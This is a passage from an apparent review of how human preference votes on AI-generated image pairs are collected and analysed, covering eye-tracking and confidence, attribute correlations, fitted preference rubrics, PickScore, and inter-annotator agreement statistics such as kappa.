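People who are unsure switch between the images more often, and not only because they take longer to decide. The researchers calculated 0.38 switches per second at low confidence, 0.34 at medium and 0.31 at high. Over an 11-second trial, that is about 4.2 switches at low confidence and 3.4 at high, a difference far too small to classify a single vote reliably.

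*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* found the same pattern with food, where more switching and longer response times both went with lower confidence. But in *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, looking back and forth before a decision went with lower confidence, while doing so afterward went with higher confidence, so a recording that runs past the decision could obscure both relationships.

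Response time does better in the last column of the table than you might expect from its 58.1%. It ranks votes from most to least doubtful almost as well as switching does, and a website can record it without special equipment. Asking people how sure they are is also cheaper than tracking their eyes. The Columbia study can't show that gaze is a better guide than people's own reports, because it used those reports as the standard for judging the gaze data.

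The cascade itself was slightly weaker when confidence was low, reaching 78% on the chosen image instead of 82–84%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret this as evidence that preferences form the same way at any level of certainty. The after-the-fact account explains it at least as simply, since someone who guesses "left" will also look left before pressing the key.

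A cascade also doesn't mean that a preference will last. Shimojo and colleagues had nine people judge the same pairs of faces on two consecutive days. The participants reversed 23.3% of their choices, and the cascade appeared in those trials too. The Columbia participants never saw a pair twice, so nobody knows whether they would have reversed their low-confidence votes more often than the others.

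### Where in the image people look

The Columbia analysis treats each image as a single region, so it can show that someone spent two seconds on mug image A, but not whether they were looking at the mugs or at the light on the table. The researchers list this as a limitation, and they also don't know whether people look at artifacts or at the parts that match the prompt.

Researchers have mapped where people look on generated images in more detail, but during other tasks. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), people had to say whether a face was real. They looked mostly at the center of the picture, where the face usually was, and looked more carefully when they believed the face was fake. *GazeFusion* (2024) tracked people's gaze as they browsed generated images, to test whether a generator could draw their eyes to chosen places. There seems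 to be no comparable map of where people look while choosing between two generated images.

*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) summarizes earlier research on text and still images as showing that people viewing AI content tend to focus on smaller, more targeted regions. Applying this to preference votes would be risky, because someone choosing a picture for their kitchen may not have the same reason to inspect ears and teeth as someone trying to spot a fake.

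Even a detailed map of where people looked would not fully settle whether they noticed the extra mug. The Columbia tracker was off by 0.76 degrees on average, or about eight millimetres on the screen, so it could show which large mug a person was looking at but perhaps not which finger. Four mugs are also few enough to take in at a glance, so a person could notice the extra one without looking straight at it. Someone could also look straight at it without counting the mugs. A simpler check would be to ask people, after they vote, how many mugs each picture had.

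## What separates the chosen image from the rejected one

Asking people how many mugs they saw tests one possible reason for a vote. To find out which qualities matter across many pairs, researchers have used three methods. Some studies asked people to judge the same pairs on separate qualities, such as beauty and anatomy, and checked which of those judgments correlate with the overall choice. Others changed one setting of a generator and checked how the votes changed. A third group fitted statistical models to existing votes to see which qualities predict the winner.

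These methods for finding out why people chose an image all have drawbacks. Asking people to rate anatomy makes them look at the hands more carefully than they otherwise would. Changing a single setting usually changes several things in the picture. A fitted model can only weigh qualities that somebody thought to measure, and if warm light and sharp detail usually appear together, you can't tell from the votes which one people liked.

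### Asking about each quality

For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, more than 40 AI researchers each compared about 30 pairs of images. The images came from open models, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a version of Stable Diffusion 3. For each pair, the researchers used a five-step scale to rate which image was better overall and on each of the six qualities listed in the first section. They could also mark a quality as not relevant.

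The study then calculated how strongly each quality correlated with the overall verdict. Aesthetics tracked the verdict closely, and style, artifacts, anatomy and composition also correlated strongly with it. The exception was object adherence, meaning whether the image contains the relevant objects from the prompt. The study suggests that it may be relatively unimportant to people's preferences.

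Raters judged the number and location of things under composition, which correlated strongly with the overall verdict. The fourth mug in image A would therefore count against it on composition but not on object adherence. Given these definitions, we can't conclude that people don't care about the prompt.

Composition also correlated strongly with object adherence. This is compatible with object adherence being only weakly related to the overall verdict, because two ratings can each correlate strongly with a third without correlating strongly with each other. If composition has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two other ratings, the correlation between those two can be anything from about −0.02 to 1.

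Careless answers probably don't explain the weak correlation. The model GPT-4o matched the raters better on objects (a correlation of 0.50) than on aesthetics (0.38), so the raters' answers about objects were probably not especially noisy.

The result for aesthetics is harder to trust. The raters could see the list of qualities, so their choice was guided, and only one person rated each pair. Someone who loves the warm light in one image may also rate its style and anatomy higher without looking closely at either. This halo effect would raise the correlations even if anatomy had no influence on the choice. The result is also less trustworthy because the wording the raters saw, "aesthetically better", is so close to "better".

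A better test would have one group judge the anatomy and another say which image they prefer. If the two judgments still correlated, one person's general impression couldn't be the cause. Some of the ratings were compared with those of college students, to check whether AI researchers have unusual taste. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the quality being rated. This suggests that the researchers' taste isn't unusual, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect, which could affect both groups in the same way. Comparing the students' anatomy ratings with the researchers' overall verdicts would be more informative.

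### Rare differences that decide the vote

More fundamentally, a weak correlation doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, because the two images in a pair may rarely differ on it. Suppose people vote on 100 pairs. In 90 of them, both images contain everything the prompt asked for. In the other 10, one image is missing an object, and the complete image wins 9 times. Missing objects can't explain most of the votes, even though an image with a missing object nearly always loses.

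Now suppose that one image is prettier in all 100 pairs, and the prettier image wins 75 of them. Beauty then has a correlation of 0.50 with the vote and objects only 0.25, even though a difference in objects decides the vote more reliably than a difference in beauty.

If each image is simply better, worse or equal on a quality, and the sides are random, the correlation is

√(share of pairs that differ) × (2 × share of those won by the better image − 1).

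For objects, the correlation is √0.1 × 0.8 = 0.25. If a weaker generator left something out in half of the pairs, the correlation would rise to 0.57 without any change in people's taste. A correlation therefore depends on the generators and prompts as well as on what people care about.

These numbers are made up, but something similar may well have happened in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*. One of its prompts was "the Taj Mahal at sunrise", and most of the models can presumably draw the Taj Mahal. The "not relevant" option could also have widened the gap. Raters often chose it for style and artifacts, and if the analysis left those answers out, it also left out many pairs in which style and artifacts could not have affected the choice. Objects are relevant to almost every prompt, so pairs in which both images had the right objects would have stayed in and lowered the correlation for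 objects.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting how often the two images differ on each quality and, when they differ, how often people choose the better one.

### Changing one setting

The guidance scale is a setting that controls how hard a diffusion model pushes an image towards the prompt. At each step of removing noise, the model makes two predictions of the noise, one using the prompt and one ignoring it. The generator then uses

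prediction without prompt + scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

At a guidance scale of 1, the generator uses the prediction made with the prompt. At 9, it goes nine times as far in the direction set by the prompt. As a result, images usually follow the prompt more closely and tend to have stronger contrast and color.

The Pick-a-Pic app varied the guidance scale, so Kirstain and colleagues could pick out votes in which both images came from the same early version of Stable Diffusion XL but were made at different scales. Images made at a scale of 9 usually beat images made at 3. These votes have an advantage over the attribute ratings because the voters weren't given a list of qualities to judge and didn't know anyone was studying the guidance scale.

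The result doesn't show what the voters liked. One voter may have chosen the image made at a setting of 9 because the image made at 3 left out a mug, and another because the red was richer. The result also provides little evidence about settings above 9, where the colors may become garish.

A more precise experiment would change the picture itself. A researcher could edit mug image A to remove one mug and leave the light as it is, then show the original to half the voters and the edited version to the other half, each against B. If A's share of the vote rose from 70% to 80% after the edit, the extra mug would have been lowering that share by about ten percentage points.

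### The aesthetics predictor on Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues found that a popular aesthetics predictor, which scores how attractive an image is without seeing the prompt, guessed votes no better than chance. On their 500 test pairs, the predictor and random guessing both scored 56.8, while CLIP-H, the older text-matching model, scored 60.8. If beauty matters as much as the attribute ratings suggest, the predictor should have done better.

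The test's handling of ties may make the aesthetics predictor look slightly worse than it is. Because the test gave half points for ties, answering "tie" every time would score 56.8 if 68 of the 500 real answers were ties, which is probably what "random" means here. The researchers also tuned how close two scores had to be to count as a tie, and the aesthetics predictor may have ended up with a tie on every pair. With that many ties, picking winners raises a model's score only if it is right on more than about 58% of the pairs that have one. A predictor that was right on 55% of them would score highest with a tie on every pair, and would look no better than chance.

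Even so, the aesthetics predictor did badly in a second test. The researchers generated several images for each prompt, had different scoring models each select one, and asked people to compare the selections. Images selected by PickScore, the researchers' own model trained on Pick-a-Pic votes, beat those selected by the aesthetics predictor 85.1% of the time. They beat images from the ordinary generator, with no selection, only 71.4% of the time. Selecting for beauty may therefore have been worse than not selecting, though nobody compared the two directly. One possible reason is that the prettiest image often strayed from the prompt.

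Aesthetics predictors do better on other datasets. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* includes results for three of these datasets. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, with images from newer generators such as GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4.

| Votes | Aesthetics predictor | CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| *ImageReward* | 57.4% | 54.3% |
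| Human Preference Dataset v2 | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference* | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| Qian and colleagues | 63.9% | 63.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the datasets treat ties differently. The figure for Human Preference Dataset v2 may be high because many of its pairs are easy, with one image better in every way. The dataset's guidelines, which put beauty ahead of prompt match, are a less likely explanation, because the CLIP model, which measures that match, does almost as well there.

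Beauty tracks the overall verdict closely in one study and predicts almost nothing in another, partly because the two studies measure different things under the same name. The attribute ratings record what one person found beautiful, moments before or after choosing an image. The predictor gives a general score for attractiveness. If the prompt asks for a gloomy swamp, a rater can call the gloomier picture more beautiful, while the predictor may score a sunny one higher.

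The pairs also differ. Those in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* came from models of very different ages, so one image was probably often much better looking than the other. Pick-a-Pic used fewer models and kept each winner on the screen for the next vote. Many of its pairs probably contained two attractive images, so people had to choose between them on some other basis. Together with the halo effect, this difference reconciles the two results. People seem to choose what they find attractive, but a general beauty score poorly predicts what a particular person will find attractive for a particular prompt.

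### Fitting weights to votes

The third method starts with a list of yes-or-no questions about an image. *VisionReward* (2024) has a model that can read images answer the questions for both images in a pair. It then uses logistic regression, a standard way of predicting an outcome with two possible values, to find the weights that best predict which image people chose. In the usual form of the method, the chance that image A wins is

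1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the sum, over all the questions, of the weight times the difference between the answers for A and B (1 for yes, 0 for no).

In an example with made-up weights, "Is the lighting attractive?" has a weight of 1.5 and "Is the number of objects right?" has a weight of 0.5. If only mug image A has attractive lighting and only mug image B has the right number of objects, *d* is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and A has a 73% chance of being chosen.

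Weights avoid the problem with rare differences because a question with the same answer for both images adds nothing to *d*. In the example with 100 pairs, fitting each quality separately gives a weight of 2.2 for objects and 1.1 for beauty, whereas the correlations ranked beauty higher.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, had models write the questions too. They took 256 votes from Pick-a-Pic and, in a separate run, 256 from Human Preference Dataset v3, choosing varied prompts and pairs with a fairly clear winner. The method has four steps:

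1. Gemini 3 Flash sees a pair, learns which image won, explains why, and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. Another model, the judge, looks at each image by itself and estimates the probability that it satisfies each rule.
3. A regression gives each rule a weight. A penalty pushes weak or redundant rules to zero, and the researchers keep about 20 rules with positive weights.
4. Gemini looks at some of the pairs that the rules got wrong and proposes new rules. The process then repeats, for up to ten rounds.

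The researchers tested the rules on votes that they had not used for fitting. They also asked each judge model to compare the two images directly, without any rules. These are the percentages of votes that each approach predicted correctly:

| Judge model | Pick-a-Pic, no rules | Pick-a-Pic, fitted rules | Dataset v3, no rules | Dataset v3, fitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 63.2 | 60.4 | 63.9 |
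| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.8 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 70.0 |

The best set of rules still mispredicts about three in ten votes. The rules may be missing something people care about, the judge may be misreading the images, or the voters may not have had much of a preference. On Pick-a-Pic, the one dataset of the two that was collected without criteria, writing the rules down didn't help the strongest judge.

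These are some of the rules and weights for the smallest judge, in shortened form:

| Pick-a-Pic rule | Weight | Dataset v3 rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unified subject, not a collage of fragments | 1.47 | Sophisticated lighting, color and atmosphere | 1.52 |
| No smudged textures or broken lines | 1.14 | A coherent subject, not a chaotic composition | 1.32 |
| A cinematic look, not a stock photo | 0.78 | Sharp, finely detailed images | 1.05 |
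| Requested text written correctly | 0.60 | Descriptors such as palette and clothing | 0.78 |
| Natural skin, hair and fabric, not "plastic" | 0.44 | Visual impact ahead of accuracy if the image looks much better | 0.76 |
| Correct anatomy ahead of beauty | 0.29 | All requested objects | 0.50 |
| All instructions, including numbers | 0.22 | No random artifacts or "melting" features | 0.44 |

It is tempting to read these lists as a ranking of what people care about. There are several reasons not to.

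When rules overlap, the weight is split among them. The Dataset v3 list has rules about including all requested objects (weight 0.50), including all primary subjects (0.10) and not leaving out objects for the sake of a pretty scene (0.02). The last rule's weight may be low only because the other two already cover it.

The penalty also shrinks a weight more when the quality rarely differs between the two images. At the strength Kao and colleagues used, the weight for objects in the 100-pair example would shrink from 2.2 to about 1.4, but the weight for beauty would shrink only from 1.10 to 1.05. A rule that distinguished the images in just two pairs would get no weight if fitted alone, even if it were right both times.

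Some of the rules can't measure what they describe. The judge sees only one image at a time, so it has no trade-off to assess when it scores the rule about putting visual impact ahead of accuracy. That rule mentions object counts and seems to settle the mug pair in favor of A, but its score may simply reflect how striking the image is. If so, its weight of 0.76 is not evidence that people knowingly forgave a wrong count.

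Keeping only positive weights is sensible for predicting votes but less so for learning about taste, because it hides any case in which people dislike something a rule scores as good. If voters preferred glossy skin, a rule favoring natural skin would get a negative weight and disappear from the list. The researchers dropped such rules because they are hard to interpret, and doing so also improved accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 63.4% on Dataset v3.

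The biggest problem is that very different lists predict the votes about equally well. With the larger Qwen judge, the top rule for Pick-a-Pic, with a weight of 1.84, concerned the texture of well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean", and the second concerned glass sculptures. Neither rule appears in the smaller judge's list, yet the two lists differed in accuracy by less than two points. Rules also carry over between datasets. With the smallest judge, the Dataset v3 rules predicted 61.7% of Pick-a-Pic votes, against 63.2% for the rules fitted to Pick-a-Pic. So the accuracy figures are decent evidence that the lists capture something about preference, but not that any single weight is right.

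*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses written criteria instead of numerical weights. A model writes five explanations of why the winning image in each pair won, and a separate check tests whether each explanation leads to the recorded winner. The model revises or discards explanations that fail, then merges the rest into one structured list of criteria. On Dataset v3, the list raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 67.2% to 70.2%.

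An explanation can pass the check without being true. "A has warmer light" predicts a vote for mug image A whether the voter saw the fourth mug and didn't mind it or never noticed it. The accuracy figures also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Without criteria, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.2% here and 60.4% in the test by Kao and colleagues, though both used votes from Dataset v3. That gap is about twice the gain from adding criteria in either study.

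### Color, detail, faces and the "AI look"

Despite these problems, some themes recur in the lists from Kao and colleagues and fit with the other evidence.

Rules about lighting or color have substantial weight in three of the four lists for the Qwen judges. The result for guidance scale is consistent with this, since a higher scale tends to strengthen color and contrast. But one Pick-a-Pic rule, with a weight of 0.35, penalizes high saturation when the prompt calls for a gritty or desaturated look.

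**Detail.** With the larger Qwen judge, the heaviest rule for Dataset v3 favors detailed textures such as skin pores and strands of hair (weight 2.03). The dataset's annotation guidelines listed fineness of detail as something to consider, so the weight may partly reflect those instructions. The Pick-a-Pic lists put less weight on sharpness and more on textures that suit the material.

**Faces and bodies.** In the larger judge's Dataset v3 list, showing the requested emotion has a weight of 1.39, and undistorted anatomy, including hands, has a weight of 0.75. For Pick-a-Pic, getting a public figure's face right has a weight of 1.63. These weights concern how well faces are done, so they don't show that adding a face to a picture wins votes.

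People can only reject an image for a distorted body if they notice the distortion. In a separate test for *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, a human evaluator judged whether computer-rendered bodies were anatomically correct. The evaluator was right 78.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A voter who is just picking a favorite probably misses more distortions than someone who is looking for them.

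**Realism.** People don't always choose the image that looks more like a photograph. Kirstain and colleagues compared people's ranking of nine models with a ranking by FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. The prompts were captions of amateur photographs. The correlation between the rankings was −0.90, so the models whose images most resembled real photographs tended to lose. Nine models are too few to make the exact figure reliable, and FID ignores the prompt. Still, people may plausibly prefer something more polished than a snapshot.

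**The "AI look".** This phrase covers at least two things, which voters seem to treat differently. One is visible failure, such as smudged textures, mangled hands and plastic skin, which the rules consistently penalize. The other is a glossy, dramatic finish, which the rules often reward, as in the Pick-a-Pic rule that favors a cinematic look over a stock photo. Someone could therefore recognize an image as AI-generated from its finish and still choose it.

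This is indirect evidence, because Gemini wrote the rules and they may reflect its biases about what looks artificial. A direct test would ask one group of people which image looks more AI-generated and another group which one they prefer. It would also need to separate what people like from what a scoring model trained on their votes overrates. That overrating becomes a problem once developers use the model to train an image generator.

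### Different prompts, different priorities

People probably care about different things for different prompts, so a single list of weights is unlikely to fit them all. Readable text, for example, matters a lot on a poster but not at all in a picture of a forest. *RubricRM* (2026) has a model write new criteria and weights for each prompt, but these are the model's predictions of what should matter and aren't measured from people's choices.

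Qian and colleagues had people write the criteria instead. For each prompt and pair of images, one annotator proposed five criteria, and others edited the list until three in a row had nothing to change. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The resulting dataset has 94,572 criteria for 23,378 pairs, or about four per pair. This is a good way to find qualities that a fixed list would miss, but it heavily guides the annotators' overall choice.

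Prompt length could also change people's priorities. A long prompt might suggest to voters that the details matter, or it might contain so many details that they stop checking them. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of which effect is stronger, and a simple correlation wouldn't be enough to tell.

Faithfulness to the prompt can correlate more strongly with votes when prompts are more detailed, even if people care about it no more than before, because more pairs contain exactly one fully correct image. Suppose a generator gets each requested detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly one of the two images is fully correct in about 10% of pairs when the prompt has one detail, and in 48% when it has ten. If the fully correct image wins 90% of such pairs in both cases, the correlation between faithfulness and the vote rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

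A fairer test would keep the images fixed and change only the prompt. Half the voters would see the mug pair with the prompt "three red mugs on a wooden table". The other half would see the same pair with a longer prompt that adds details both images already get right, such as the color of the wall and the grain of the wood. The fourth mug would be the only counting mistake with both prompts, so any change in B's share of the votes would come from the longer prompt.

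## Checking whether annotators agree, and what disagreement means

Anyone who relies on image votes needs to know whether other people would have voted the same way. Researchers usually check this by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often several people give the same answer when they judge the same pairs. The result depends on how similar people's tastes are, but also on how hard the pairs were to judge and how the researcher handled ties.

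### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of image pairs on which two annotators give the same answer. If they choose the same image in 80 out of 100 pairs, their raw agreement is 80%. With three or more annotators, raw agreement is the average across every pair of annotators.

Some of this agreement would happen anyway, since two people flipping coins would choose the same image half the time. Kappa corrects for that:

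kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often people give each answer. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, multiplies one annotator's share of each answer by the other's and adds the products. Fleiss' kappa, for larger groups, pools everyone's answers, squares each answer's share and adds the squares. If 70% of all answers favor model X and 30% favor model Y, chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Raw agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.52. Kappa can therefore fall when one answer becomes more popular, even if people agree as often as before.

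### Three people and 400 pairs

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, trained an image generator to draw colored shapes in the right numbers and positions, using code to check each picture. They then had three annotators compare the same 400 pairs of images. Each pair had one image from a model with this training and one from a matching model without it. The annotators chose the image they preferred given the prompt, or declared a tie. They didn't know which model had made which image, and each saw the pairs in a different random order.

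When two annotators both chose an image, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. But Fleiss' kappa, calculated with ties as a third answer, was only 0.49. Both figures come from the same votes, and the published counts are detailed enough to show why they differ.

With three twosomes and 400 pairs, there are 1,200 comparisons between annotators. In 886 of them, both people chose the same image, and in 171 they chose opposite images. Both declared a tie in 21, and in the remaining 122 one declared a tie while the other chose an image. The agreement rate depends on what those last two groups count as:

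| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 83.8% |
| Give half a point when only one person declares a tie | 80.7% |
| Replace each tie with a coin flip (average result) | 79.8% |
| Count a tie as a third answer | 75.6% |

All of these are valid, but they measure different things. The first row shows whether people with a preference share it, and the last shows whether a different annotator would have produced the same label. The coin flips estimate what would have happened without a tie button, assuming people with no preference choose at random.

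Correcting for chance accounts for the rest of the drop. The models trained on shapes got about 67% of the votes and the models they were compared with got 26%, with 7% ties, so chance agreement is about 0.52. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.49. Leaving out the ties would raise kappa to about 0.60.

A smaller correction for chance agreement is arguably justified. The annotators couldn't tell which model had made which image, so someone who was guessing couldn't have favored the trained one. If the labels were "image 1" and "image 2", numbered at random, the same votes would give a kappa of about 0.56. That kappa measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce, while the published 0.49 measures agreement about individual pairs beyond what a general preference for one model would produce.

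The three annotators used the tie button at very different rates, which helps explain why there were only 21 shared ties among the 143 comparisons with at least one tie. The counts imply that they declared 48, 7 and 27 ties. If each had placed those ties at random, only four or five comparisons would have had two. The annotator with seven ties shared six of them with the annotator who had 48. The annotators seem to have largely agreed about which pairs were close, but not about how close a pair had to be to count as a tie. Kappa treats that difference as just as serious as choosing opposite images, so opposite choices should be reported separately. Here they make up 14% of comparisons.

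The 83.8% agreement rate also depends on the prompts. A fifth of them asked for colored shapes, and on those the trained models won 93.3% of the votes in one of the study's two comparisons and 89.2% in the other. If a model wins 93% of the votes and there are no ties, two annotators must agree on at least 86% of the pairs. On prompts from the benchmark DrawBench, one of the trained models won only 57.5%, so annotators could have disagreed much more often. The 83.8% averages over both kinds of prompt, and a study with fewer shape prompts might well have found less agreement.

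### Close pairs divide people

Wu and colleagues reported annotator agreement for every pair of image sources in the test set of Human Preference Dataset v2. The lowest was 61.6%, for two of the weaker generators, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. The highest was 93.1%, for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an early system whose images were half as wide. The low agreement on two weak generators suggests that agreement depends on the gap in quality between the images rather than on how good they are.

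Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, CogView2 and DALL-E 2 were fairly evenly matched, and agreement averaged 65% when two of them were compared. It averaged 92% when one of them was compared with GLIDE. The annotators and instructions were the same, so the choice of pairs alone changed agreement by more than 26 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also plotted agreement against the difference in score from HPS v2, their own scoring model, and found the same pattern. That plot is slightly circular because HPS v2 learned from votes by the same team of annotators. If they split evenly between two generators, training on their votes will tend to give the two similar scores. The figures for the individual generators don't have this problem.

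These results matter for the training data too, because its generated images came from those four evenly matched models. Only one person ranked each training group, so nobody can measure agreement directly. If the training pairs divided people as much as the test pairs did, two annotators would have agreed about 65% of the time. A single label would then match the majority's choice on at most about 77% of pairs.

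Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) rely on a similar idea in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, where they train generators on easy pairs before hard ones. They rank images with a reward model and assume that the preferred image is more obvious when the two are far apart in the ranking. The votes from Wu and colleagues support this as an average tendency across generators. But two images can have similar scores either because everyone is nearly indifferent between them or because half the people strongly prefer one and half the other.

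### Comparing 59.9% with 76.5%

Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 59.9% for Human Preference Dataset v2 and 76.5% for their own version 3. They take this as a clear sign that version 3 is better constructed.

Ma and colleagues define convergence only in words, as agreement among annotators on pairs with the same prompt, so it isn't clear what the numbers measure. The 59.9% is lower than all 45 agreement figures that Wu and colleagues published for version 2, which average about 78%, so the two teams must have calculated agreement differently. Convergence may be on a scale where chance agreement counts as zero, as with kappa. Until someone publishes the formula, the 76.5% can't be compared with the 78% or with the 83.8% from the 400 pairs.

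Even if Ma and colleagues used the same formula for both datasets, version 3 differs from version 2 in three ways that would raise agreement without making annotators more careful.

One possible explanation is that the pairs were easier to judge. Version 3 combines old generators such as GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.1 with newer ones such as FLUX.1, and adds photographs selected for high aesthetic scores. The researchers paired images from the same prompt in every possible combination, so some pairs must have had one image that was much better than the other. In version 2, changing the pairs was enough to move agreement by 26 points, so easier pairs could plausibly explain the whole 16.6-point difference here.

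The other two changes were the entry test, which favored people who shared the artists' taste, and the new instructions. All three changes happened together, so the published averages can't show how much each contributed. The number of raters per pair also varied. If the researchers kept adding raters until a pair met their 90% agreement target, the average would be too high, because they would stop whenever the votes happened to agree.

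Some evidence suggests that the votes in version 2 are not especially erratic. The scoring model that Ma and colleagues trained mostly on newer data predicted 85.4% of the version 2 test votes but only 76.9% of those in version 3. If annotators had agreed much less in version 2, their votes should have been harder to predict. The test sets differ in other ways, so this is only a hint. A proper comparison would require giving a few hundred version 2 pairs to three groups: half the version 3 raters with the old instructions, the other half with the new ones, and people who hadn't taken the entry test.

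The same caution applies to another pair of figures. For the dataset behind *ImageReward*, Wu and colleagues list 65.3% agreement between single annotators, but only 53.9% between a single annotator and the average of several. These figures can't both come from one consistent measure, because a randomly chosen person is always at least as likely to match the majority as to match another random person. If 70% of people choose image A, for example, a random person matches the majority 70% of the time and another random person 58% of the time.

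### Authors and onlookers

So far, everyone has been judging somebody else's prompts. In Pick-a-Pic, the voter had usually written the prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues had onlookers and scoring models predict the author's choice on 500 test pairs, with half points for some ties, these were the scores:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8 |
| CLIP-H | 60.8 |
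| ImageReward's scoring model | 61.1 |
| Human Preference Score, first version | 66.7 |
| Human onlookers | 68.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 |

The score of 68.0 includes half points, so it is not the share of choices that the onlookers got right. They named the chosen image in about 71% of the pairs that had one, assuming that 68 of the authors' 500 answers were ties, as the random score suggests, and that the onlookers never declared a tie.

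Onlookers still failed to predict many votes, but this doesn't prove that authors have special knowledge, because onlookers might disagree with each other just as often. The author's agreement with onlookers should be compared with how often two onlookers agree on the same pairs. If onlookers match each other 85% of the time and the author only 71%, the author is probably using something that isn't in the prompt, or is less consistent than they are. If onlookers also match each other 71% of the time, the author is choosing much as another onlooker would.

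### Is PickScore better than people?

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5 "superhuman", but only compared with people who don't know what the prompt's writer had in mind. The evidence for even this limited claim is weak.

PickScore's lead over the onlookers is 2.5 points, or 12 to 13 pairs out of 500. With a test this small, each score has a standard error of about two points. The ±0.142 that the researchers report for PickScore doesn't include this uncertainty, because it measures only the variation between three training runs.

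PickScore and the onlookers judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise because an unusually easy set would raise both scores. How much this helps depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on 25% of the pairs, and we ignore half points, the 95% margin of error on PickScore's lead is about 4.4 points either way. The lead would be statistically significant only if exactly one was right on fewer than about 8% of pairs, which is unlikely when each was wrong so often. The result is compatible with PickScore being somewhat better than the onlookers, equally good, or slightly worse.

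The scoring rule also favors the models, because the researchers tuned each model's tie threshold to maximize its score. The onlookers had a tie button but no such tuning, and few of them would have worked out that declaring a tie earns more points on average than following a hunch with a 55% chance of being right.

The "human experts" were the researchers' friends and colleagues, so professional artists or regular users of image generators might not score 68.0. PickScore was also trained on 583,747 votes from the site's users. The comparison would be fairer if the human experts could study a few hundred of those votes before the test.

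A model can predict which image someone chose more accurately than a typical person can, even if it detects nothing in the images that the person misses. Suppose 60% of people prefer mug image A and 40% prefer B. Someone who guesses by giving their own preference will, on average, match a randomly chosen person's choice 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that has learned that most people prefer A, and so always answers A, is right 60% of the time.

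Wu and colleagues report that the model HPS v2 reached 83.3% accuracy on a test set where single annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. But a single annotator matched the group's averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, slightly better than the model.

### Telling error from taste

A 60–40 vote among a hundred people can arise in two ways. Their tastes may differ, so that sixty always pick A and forty always pick B. Or they may all have the same weak preference for A, and each picks it 60% of the time.

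Inter-annotator agreement can't distinguish these groups, because two people drawn at random give the same answer about 52% of the time in either group. Collecting more votes won't distinguish them either.

Asking the same people again helps distinguish the two groups. In the first group, everyone repeats their earlier answer, so self-agreement is 100%. In the second group, a person picks A twice with probability 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.16, so self-agreement is 52%.

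Real groups will mostly fall somewhere in between. Suppose self-agreement is 80% and agreement between different people is 52%. People then disagree with each other 48% of the time, but 20 of those percentage points would remain even if everyone were compared only with themselves. The other 28 come from lasting differences between people. In general, if each person *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of picking A, then

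self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of *pᵢ*.

The variance is zero when everyone has the same leaning, and grows as people's tastes move apart.

The formula assumes that people answer afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, the formula will count inconsistency as taste. The same happens if they press the same button out of habit, unless the images swap sides the second time. A longer delay between the two answers reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds.

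Self-agreement also limits how much agreement to expect between people. In the face experiment by Shimojo and colleagues, people made the same choice from one day to the next 76.7% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and that level of consistency would also agree only about 76.7% of the time. The faces were closely matched, so the limit for generated images could be higher or lower, but 90% agreement would be an unrealistic target for pairs like that. A team could reach it only by dropping the close pairs or by telling people how to choose.

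How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Clearer images, shorter sessions or more votes per pair can help if annotators answer inconsistently. If people have different tastes, there is no single correct label, and recording a 60–40 split as "A wins" discards the preference of 40% of them.

Even without repeats, a record of who cast each vote can reveal lasting differences between annotators. If two annotators agree with each other on 90% of pairs but with a third on only 60%, they probably share a taste that the third doesn't. In the 400-pair study, the three annotators, compared two at a time, agreed on 84.9%, 81.9% and 84.6% of the pairs where both made a choice. These rates show no sign of opposing camps, though three people could hardly reveal many. Human Preference Dataset v2 doesn't record which annotator gave which answer. According to its documentation, it is usually hard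 to tell whether disagreement comes from noise or from different aesthetic criteria.

### Whose taste the votes represent

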